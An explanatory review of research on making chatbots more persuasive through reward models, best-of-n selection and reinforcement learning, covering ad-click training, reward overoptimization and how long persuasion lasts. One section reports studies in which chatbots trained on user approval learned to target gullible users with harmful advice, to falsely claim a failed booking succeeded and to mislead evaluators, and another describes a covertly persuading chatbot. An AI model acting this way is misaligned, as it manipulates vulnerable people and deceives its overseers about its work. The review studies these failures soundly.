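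Training can also be combined with selection at the time of use. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trains models for use with best-of-n selection. Each update needs n fresh drafts, which could require too much computation according to the paper, so it uses an imitation of the best-of-n policy as an approximation that requires less.

### Reinforcement on advertising clicks

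The closest large experiment with measured human behaviour comes from advertising. Meta offers advertisers a tool in which a language model suggests variations of their ad text, from which they pick up to five versions to run. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) reinforced that model using click-through rates, the share of views that lead to a click.

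Jiang and colleagues first trained a reward model on data from advertisers, who had long tested several human-written texts for the same advertisement while keeping the picture, title and target audience unchanged. These tests provided about 7 million pairs that differed only in the main text, and each text had at least 2,000 views. The reward model learned to predict which text in a pair had the higher click rate, using the standard comparison formula for human preferences. A reward model trained on the click rates themselves was worse at ranking similar texts, probably because it also had to fit differences in click rates between products.

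On new pairs, the reward model chose the right text only about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Noise in the labels limits the accuracy it could reach. At a click rate of 3%, a text with 2,000 views gets about 60 clicks, and two equally good texts would typically differ by about 11 clicks by chance, so no model can predict which of them will get more.

Accuracy can be much higher when the differences are clear. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on old headline tests from the website Upworthy, and it picked the winner in 86.5% of later tests. But they used only the clearest pair from each experiment, and only if the difference was statistically significant.

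Their results also suggest that texts don't need to be compared in pairs. A version that scored each headline alone reached 87.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the version given the competing headlines together. Its training included a separate term for each article's appeal, so a headline got no credit for a popular topic. This is close to adjusting a participant's final attitude for her initial one.

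Jiang and colleagues then used PPO to train a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the usual KL penalty from the reward, along with a length penalty because the model had tended to write texts that were too long. The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the model.

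In a ten-week test in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned a tool that used either the reinforced model or one that had only learned to imitate curated rewrites. The reinforced model raised click rates by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Dividing all clicks by all views gives a larger difference, 3.44% against 3.04%.

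Better texts may explain only part of the gain. Advertisers with the reinforced model created 18.5% more variations, although the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, so having more of them could increase clicks even if the average text were no better. In effect, the advertisers and the delivery system selected among the texts after the model wrote them.

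We also can't tell from the trial whether reinforcement beats reranking, because nobody tested the imitation model with the reward model choosing among its drafts. Training was a single round on past data, with no feedback from clicks on the model's own texts. Updating the reward model with those clicks might have corrected some of its mistakes.

### Other generators trained on A/B tests

Smaller projects have trained text generators on A/B tests, which show different versions of a text to randomly chosen users. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) used A/B tests of email subject lines to train a reward model, then tried both selecting the best of several subject lines and fine-tuning the generator. Angelopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned language models on A/B tests of emails, and the models' subject lines got more clicks than human-written ones, according to *Aligning Language Models with Observational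 Data* (2025).

According to that paper, using ordinary records when no experiment is available is also risky. A publisher may write headlines differently in an election month and get more clicks for reasons unrelated to the wording, and a model trained on those records would learn to imitate the election headlines.

A generator can overuse what works even when its training data come from randomized tests. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, standard fine-tuning on A/B-tested content increased the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Selection limits this kind of drift. If the original model used the word in 0.7% of headlines, choosing among 12 drafts could raise the share to at most 8.1%, the chance that at least one draft contains it. The paper proposes giving the model tested explanations of why content attracts readers, such as a gap in their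 knowledge that they want to fill, alongside the outcomes.

Reinforcement can also reduce the variety of outputs. *Beyond Quality* (2025) says that training for headline quality or clicks often makes outputs homogeneous, and proposes rewarding diversity as well. For a persuasive chatbot, less variety would also leave a reward model less to choose from, so the combined gain from reinforcement and selection would probably be smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

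### How clicks differ from changed attitudes

Clicks are easier to learn from than attitude shifts. Thousands of people see the same advertisement, so its click rate averages over many viewers, whereas a chatbot's reply usually goes to one person and never appears again. Measuring clicks also doesn't require a questionnaire, so there is no worry that people are answering just to be polite.

But a click is weak evidence of what someone believes. The woman from the earlier example might click on "The shocking truth about net zero" because she thinks it is nonsense. A text that fully answers her question could change her mind and leave her with no reason to click. Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to train on.

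Before training on clicks, Jung and An's model was right only 53.7% of the time when asked which headline it would click on as a reader. It favoured headlines with question marks, which attracted fewer clicks. But success with one kind of behaviour didn't guarantee success with another, and a model trained on video captions correctly predicted which of two videos someone would watch for longer only about 56% of the time. Jung and An used their models only to predict behaviour, and they say that using one as a reward for a text generator is untested.

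The advertising trial is good evidence that reinforcement on a weak reward model can change what people do, but we can't use it to estimate how many points the same method would shift attitudes.

### When the reward is the user's approval

An influential warning about reinforcement comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a safety-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from users simulated by another language model. They used KTO, a training method that learns from separate examples of good and bad replies, and repeated it over several rounds with fresh conversations each time.

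In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to simulated users. Some were gullible and rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes, such as returning to drugs, while the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the background information didn't describe these users as gullible.

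The original model almost always behaved well in the therapy conversations, but harmful replies became common within a few rounds of reinforcement. A persuasion reward model that receives personal information could also favour different replies for susceptible people when selecting among 12 drafts. But it could select a harmful reply only if the drafts included one, and the original model rarely writes them.

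The safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets with a broken tool, unfiltered training taught it to claim that the booking had succeeded, and filtered training taught it to talk users out of the trip. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the changes.

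No one knows how common such users are among real people, and the simulated ones rewarded harmful replies because the researchers designed them to. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users, and explain that repeatedly training on people would be costly and ethically difficult. They cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

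Han and colleagues have since trained a chatbot on the approval of real users, though not to study manipulation. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained the chatbot in repeated rounds on the best of four drafts, with a KL penalty and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live randomized test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts increased their rate by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased it by 28%.

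The more heavily trained version also began saying goodbye when users didn't want to leave, because people often give a heart to a friendly farewell. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship conversations. The researchers didn't test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently, so the finding about the 2% still hasn't been tested directly on real users.

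Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. That could be a serious loss for a chatbot meant to persuade, because it uses the answers to choose its next arguments.

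## Does selection overfit to the reward model?

A system can do well on its reward and still get worse at what people want from it. Meta's chatbot, for example, got more heart reactions partly by saying goodbye too early. Selection with a persuasion reward model can go wrong in three ways. The model can overestimate how much the chosen replies will shift people's attitudes. Adding more drafts can make the chosen replies less persuasive, which is overoptimization. Or selection can raise the persuasive effect at the end of a survey without changing what people think a month later, or what they do. The political experiments make it unlikely that selection with 12 drafts was pure overfitting in the open-weight models, but they provide much less evidence about overoptimization and almost none about lasting effects.

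### When the scores are too optimistic

Suppose the true effects of the replies a chatbot might send have a standard deviation of 1 point. The reward model's score for each reply is the true effect plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or 3.16 points. The best of 12 scores is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so

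predicted gain = 1.63 × 3.16 ≈ 5.15 points.

True effects account for only a tenth of the variance in the scores (1 out of 10). If both true effects and errors are normally distributed, a tenth of the predicted gain is real:

real gain = 5.15 × 1/10 ≈ 0.52 points.

The other 4.6 points are error. The highest of 12 scores usually belongs to a reply that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

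Selection still gained 0.52 points despite the optimistic scores, and shrinking all the scores towards their mean wouldn't change which reply scores highest. The danger is that a developer believes the prediction and so pays for 12 drafts per reply or announces a very persuasive chatbot.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. The developer can compare scores with measured attitude shifts in conversations that the reward model hasn't seen, then shrink the scores towards their mean until they match the measured shifts on average. In the example, that means dividing each score's distance from the mean by ten. A model trained to minimise squared error should learn to do this without a separate correction, since predicting the average outcome minimises that error. But a model that has memorised noise in its training conversations will give new ones scores that are too extreme.

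### When more drafts make the reply worse

With normal errors, extra drafts never hurt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula behind the example. If the errors average zero,

expected true effect = mean + (score − mean) × T / (T + E),

where T is the variance of the true effects and E is the variance of the errors. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected true effect. Larger errors make the gain smaller but can't reverse it. Very large normal errors are so rare that an extremely high score usually takes both a good reply and a lucky error.

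If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a few replies get scores that are far too high. With enough drafts, one of these replies will nearly always be among them and be selected, whatever its true effect. If these errors are unrelated to persuasiveness, the selected reply is then no better on average than a random draft, and the gain from selection rises at first and later falls back towards zero as the number of drafts grows. If the overrated replies are less persuasive than average, selection eventually does worse than sending the first draft.

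For example, suppose one draft in a hundred contains a dramatic statistic. The reward model always scores that draft highest, but people find the statistic so implausible that the draft is 1 point less persuasive than an average one. All other drafts behave as before.

| Drafts | Predicted gain, normal errors | Real gain, normal errors | Real gain with the overrated statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
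| 12 | 5.15 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 5.91 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 7.93 | 0.79 | −0.34 |

The real gain peaks at ten or eleven drafts. A test with four drafts would give hardly any warning of the decline after that, because the statistic would appear in only 4% of the replies sent, compared with 63% with 100 drafts.

A persuasion reward model could plausibly make systematic errors of this kind. For example, because of the confounding described earlier, its score for a single reply full of statistics may include the persuasive effect of the facts that usually followed such replies in the training conversations.

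### What experiments on overoptimization found

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far one can optimize against a reward model before the true outcome gets worse. Asking people to judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected replies by a smaller model's score and used the large model's score as the true outcome.

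The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. α is the initial slope, and β determines how quickly the gains disappear. The slope at any point is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It is back to zero at d = α/β. That is twice the distance, and four times the divergence in nats. If the peak were at 12 drafts, or 1.57 nats, selection would have lost its whole benefit at 6.3 nats, or about 1,400 drafts.

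The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. More training data led to higher true scores and less overoptimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once didn't help. This suggests that a reward model for persuasion would benefit more from conversations with more people than from further training on the same conversations.

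These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the labels had no noise because the reply that the large model scored higher always counted as better. Attitude shifts are extremely noisy, so neither the figure of 2,000 comparisons nor the position of the peak carries over to persuasion. The experiments also cast some doubt on the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. It had about the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

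*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the people. It finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence budget. While K is the smaller of the two, more selection helps. Once log M is smaller, only more data helps, and not by much. If the same rule held for the political reward model, and data were the limit, tripling its 56,283 conversations would improve performance by only about 5%. But the formula leaves out the constants, which would depend on how noisy the labels are, so we can't use it to calculate where the limit lies for persuasion.

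Overfitting also appears when outputs are checked against known answers instead of judged by another model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n selection to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The share of correct answers rose and then fell as the number of drafts grew.

Khalaf and colleagues explain the possible shapes of the curve mathematically. Let u again be the share of possible replies that score lower than a given reply, and let g(u) be the average true effect of replies at that rank. With n drafts, the expected true effect is

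∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ g(u) du.

As n grows, selection puts more weight on the replies with the highest scores. Adding drafts therefore starts to reduce persuasiveness if those replies are less persuasive than the ones ranked just below them. The paper describes four possible patterns as n grows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. It calls the rise and fall "inevitable", but its theorem also allows steady improvement.

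The theorem also seems too strong as stated. It allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but the curve could have several if g went down, up and down again among the very highest scores. The curve does have a single peak whenever g rises once and then falls, and in that case a developer can stop adding drafts at the first clear decline.

### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to use fewer drafts. Another is to rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-n selection picks each draft i with probability

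exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ),

where rᵢ is its score. A λ of zero means choosing at random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n selection.

The four invented replies to the woman worried about her bills have scores of 10.5, 8.3, 7.2 and 6.0. Ordinary selection always sends the first one and gains 1.0 point over a random choice. With λ = 0.5, the system sends the first reply 61% of the time and the others 20%, 12% and 6% of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.5 points. Hedging therefore protects against a misleading top score, but it reduces the gain whenever the highest-scoring reply really is a good one.

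Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of drafts from a Poisson distribution and adding one, so that there is always at least one draft. They show that this method, which has only one setting to adjust, comes very close to the ideal trade-off between score and divergence that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty optimizes for. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the best setting for either method, or the best n for ordinary selection.

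HedgeTune needs examples with both reward-model scores and true rewards. A computer can supply the true rewards for maths problems, but each one for persuasion takes a conversation with a person whose attitude varies by about 15 points for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Tuning the system would therefore require a separate, large experiment.

Other remedies lower the scores of doubtful replies. Huang and colleagues (2025) penalise high scores that are uncertain, according to *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that their method is too conservative in practice because it rejects better replies that are slightly unusual. Its own method trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies, and lowers a reply's score when the prediction is poor, since the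 reply is then probably unusual. With this method, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as the number of drafts increased.

A penalty on unusual replies might work less well for persuasion, because the best reply to someone's particular worry may well be unusual. By the sixth turn of a conversation with selection, the whole conversation is unusual. A strong penalty could cancel much of the gain from selection.

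The evidence for hedging is mixed too. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* tested soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. No single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of error, and the paper calls the improvement modest. None of these studies tested a persuasion reward model.

### Did selection overfit in the political experiments?

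The strongest evidence against pure overfitting is the 2.32pp gain in the open-weight models. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this gain by randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without selection. A reward model that had only memorised its training conversations couldn't have produced it.

Some of these participants may also have been in the first experiment, since many people took part more than once. Random assignment spread repeat participants evenly between the groups, so they can't explain the gain unless the reward model ranked replies better for people whose data it was trained on.

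Every issue in the tests of selection had probably appeared in the reward model's training data, though. The training conversations covered 707 issues, the same number as all three experiments combined. The model may have learned which arguments work on particular issues, such as council tax, and might not do as well on an issue that arises next year. A campaign could collect new conversations on its own issues, but that would take time and money.

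The experiments also can't show whether more drafts would help or hurt, because the models changed along with the number of drafts. Even a direct comparison of 12 and 20 drafts would reveal little. If the gain followed Gao and colleagues' curve and peaked at 12 drafts, it would be only 2% smaller with 20. Without overfitting, it would be about 15% larger.

There also seems to be no published comparison between the gain the reward model predicted and the gain the researchers measured. They could calculate the predicted gain from the draft scores they already have, without recruiting anyone. If the scores predicted a total gain of 10pp for the open-weight models, where the measured gain was 2.32pp, we would know that they greatly overestimated it. The comparison still wouldn't show whether choosing from 100 drafts would give worse results than choosing from 12.

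Outside politics, Jiang and colleagues' advertising model clearly overoptimized against a reward model trained on human behaviour, but they used reinforcement learning rather than selection.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes a case where extra optimization seems to have had no effect. After fine-tuning on persuasive examples, further training on preferred and rejected responses changed the average attitude shift only from 0.178 to 0.185 (p = 0.81), though the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

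### Why selection did so little for developer models

Selection changed the persuasive effect of the developer post-trained models by −0.08pp in the second experiment and +0.80pp in the third. The first figure has a standard error of about 0.5pp, so both results are compatible with the same small gain.

As noted earlier, the drafts may be too similar, or the reward model may transfer poorly to chatbots it wasn't trained on. A third possible reason is that overoptimization cancelled the gain, which could happen if the reward model overrates something these chatbots often write.

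Gao and colleagues' results are weak evidence against overoptimization. In their experiments, a 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion. But the gap between the selected replies' scores and their true quality was almost the same for both models, and true quality peaked at almost the same divergence. The larger model gained less because it had less room to improve. The same may be true of GPT-4.5, although its training differs from Llama's in many other ways.

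One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would choose a developer model and randomly assign each participant to a version that sends its first draft or the best of 4, 12 or 100 drafts. For half the participants, the model would have to make a different argument in each draft. The researchers would keep all the scores and include some issues that the reward model was not trained on.

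| Explanation | Gain predicted by the scores | Measured gain as drafts increase | Measured gain with varied arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts too similar | Small | Small, rises slowly | Clearly larger |
| Poor transfer | Small or large | Near zero | Still near zero |
| Overoptimization | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Still rises, then falls |

If poor transfer is the problem, a reward model trained on conversations with the new chatbot should produce a larger gain. If the gain disappears only on the new issues, the reward model has learned about particular topics rather than about persuasion in general.

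It would be easiest to start with an open-weight model, where selection has a larger effect and a test needs fewer participants. Selecting from 100 drafts should gain about 3.6pp if there is no overoptimization, but only about 1.7pp if the gain peaks at 12 drafts. Given the 15-point spread in people's outcomes, about 2,100 participants divided between 12 and 100 drafts would be enough to distinguish these predictions. The developer models' gain is about a third as large, so the same comparison would need roughly ten times as many people.

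The experiment could also use selection in only the first or the last few turns. If selection works well early but not late, the likely cause is that the earlier selected replies have made the conversation unlike those the reward model was trained on.

### Does the extra persuasion last?

Even a perfect reward model would predict only a person's attitude immediately after a conversation. The one-month follow-up couldn't test whether the effect of selection lasts, because it was part of the first experiment, which didn't use selection. If the extra effect from selection faded as much as GPT-4o's effect did in that experiment, where 36% to 42% remained after a month, it would fall from 2.32pp to between 0.8 and 1.0pp.

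But it could fade at a different rate. Suppose each reply's effect is the sum of a lasting part and a part that fades within a month, and the two vary independently between replies. The reward model can't tell them apart, because its training data contain only the total. For selection, the fading part then acts just like the error in the first example, and

lasting share of the gain = L / (L + F),

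where L and F are the variances of the lasting and fading parts. If both parts have the same standard deviation, half of the gain lasts. If the fading part has twice the standard deviation, only a fifth does. If replies with a strong immediate effect tend to have a weak lasting one, perhaps because they annoy people on reflection, selection could even reduce the lasting effect.

The 36% to 42% figure doesn't help distinguish these cases, because it is the share of the average effect that lasts, and selection depends on how replies differ.

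In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI had kept 14% of its original effect at follow-up, and human persuaders had kept 5%. The researchers had thought that AI's long, fast messages might leave people little time to think of objections, and attitudes formed without much thought tend to fade faster. They saw no sign of faster fading. Since selection also adds factual claims, this is mildly reassuring about how long its effect would last, but the study compared AI with humans and didn't use a reward model.

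A direct test would be to resurvey participants from the groups with and without selection after a month. If about 0.9pp of the gain remained, researchers would need around 9,000 returning participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. They could then train a new reward model on the later attitudes. This would cost far more than training on immediate shifts, because the later attitudes are probably even noisier and many people don't return for a second survey.

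### From attitudes to donations

The 2026 study also tested whether AI can persuade people to donate real money. The 2,888 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser, or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

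This shows that a persuasive chatbot can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when acting takes one click and the money is a bonus they have just received. When the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

The result doesn't show whether selection would increase donations, because the researchers steered Claude only by prompting it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. A reward model trained on policy attitudes might have scored quite different replies higher.

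According to the same study, earlier research found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) explains that if the two effects are largely unrelated, we can't assume that whatever works better on attitudes also works better on behaviour. This applies to a reward model, which compares drafts in this way at every turn. A model trained on attitudes that favours more information could leave the number of people who sign a petition unchanged, or even lower it.

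Researchers could address this by training on behaviour, although many actions give a reward model less to learn from. Signing a petition, for example, is a yes-or-no outcome. If 10% of people sign, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, twice that of adjusted attitudes, so researchers would need four times as many conversations to detect a difference of the same number of points.

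### What happens outside a survey

In surveys, people are paid to talk to a chatbot about politics. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people aren't asked to discuss politics. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

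Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

The comparison is convincing on that point, because the open conversation worked on participants from the same experiment. But the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may not have been often. So the result is mainly evidence about how rarely people give a chatbot the chance to persuade them, and less about how persuasive it is when they do.

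The abstract doesn't mention selection by a reward model. Selection could make each reply more persuasive, but it can't make people bring up economic policy. If selection increased the covert effect by about a third, the same proportion as for open-weight models in the survey, the effect would rise from 0.034 to 0.045 standard deviations.

Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that attention is harder to get than a persuasive message. Figures from the 2026 US midterm campaigns fit this. A partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that the firm had sent over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 messages. Raising that rate to 1.5 would increase total persuasion about as much as a reward model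 that made every conversation a third more persuasive.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasion measured in studies hasn't carried over to the real world at all. He reasons that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had such a powerful tool, we should be able to see its effects. But if a conversation shifts people by 10 points and 1.2% of the people a campaign contacts have one, the average shift is 0.12 points, which is too small to identify in an election result. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against mass persuasion by chatbots so far, but it doesn't show whether the conversations that do take place are persuasive, or whether a reward model would make them more so.
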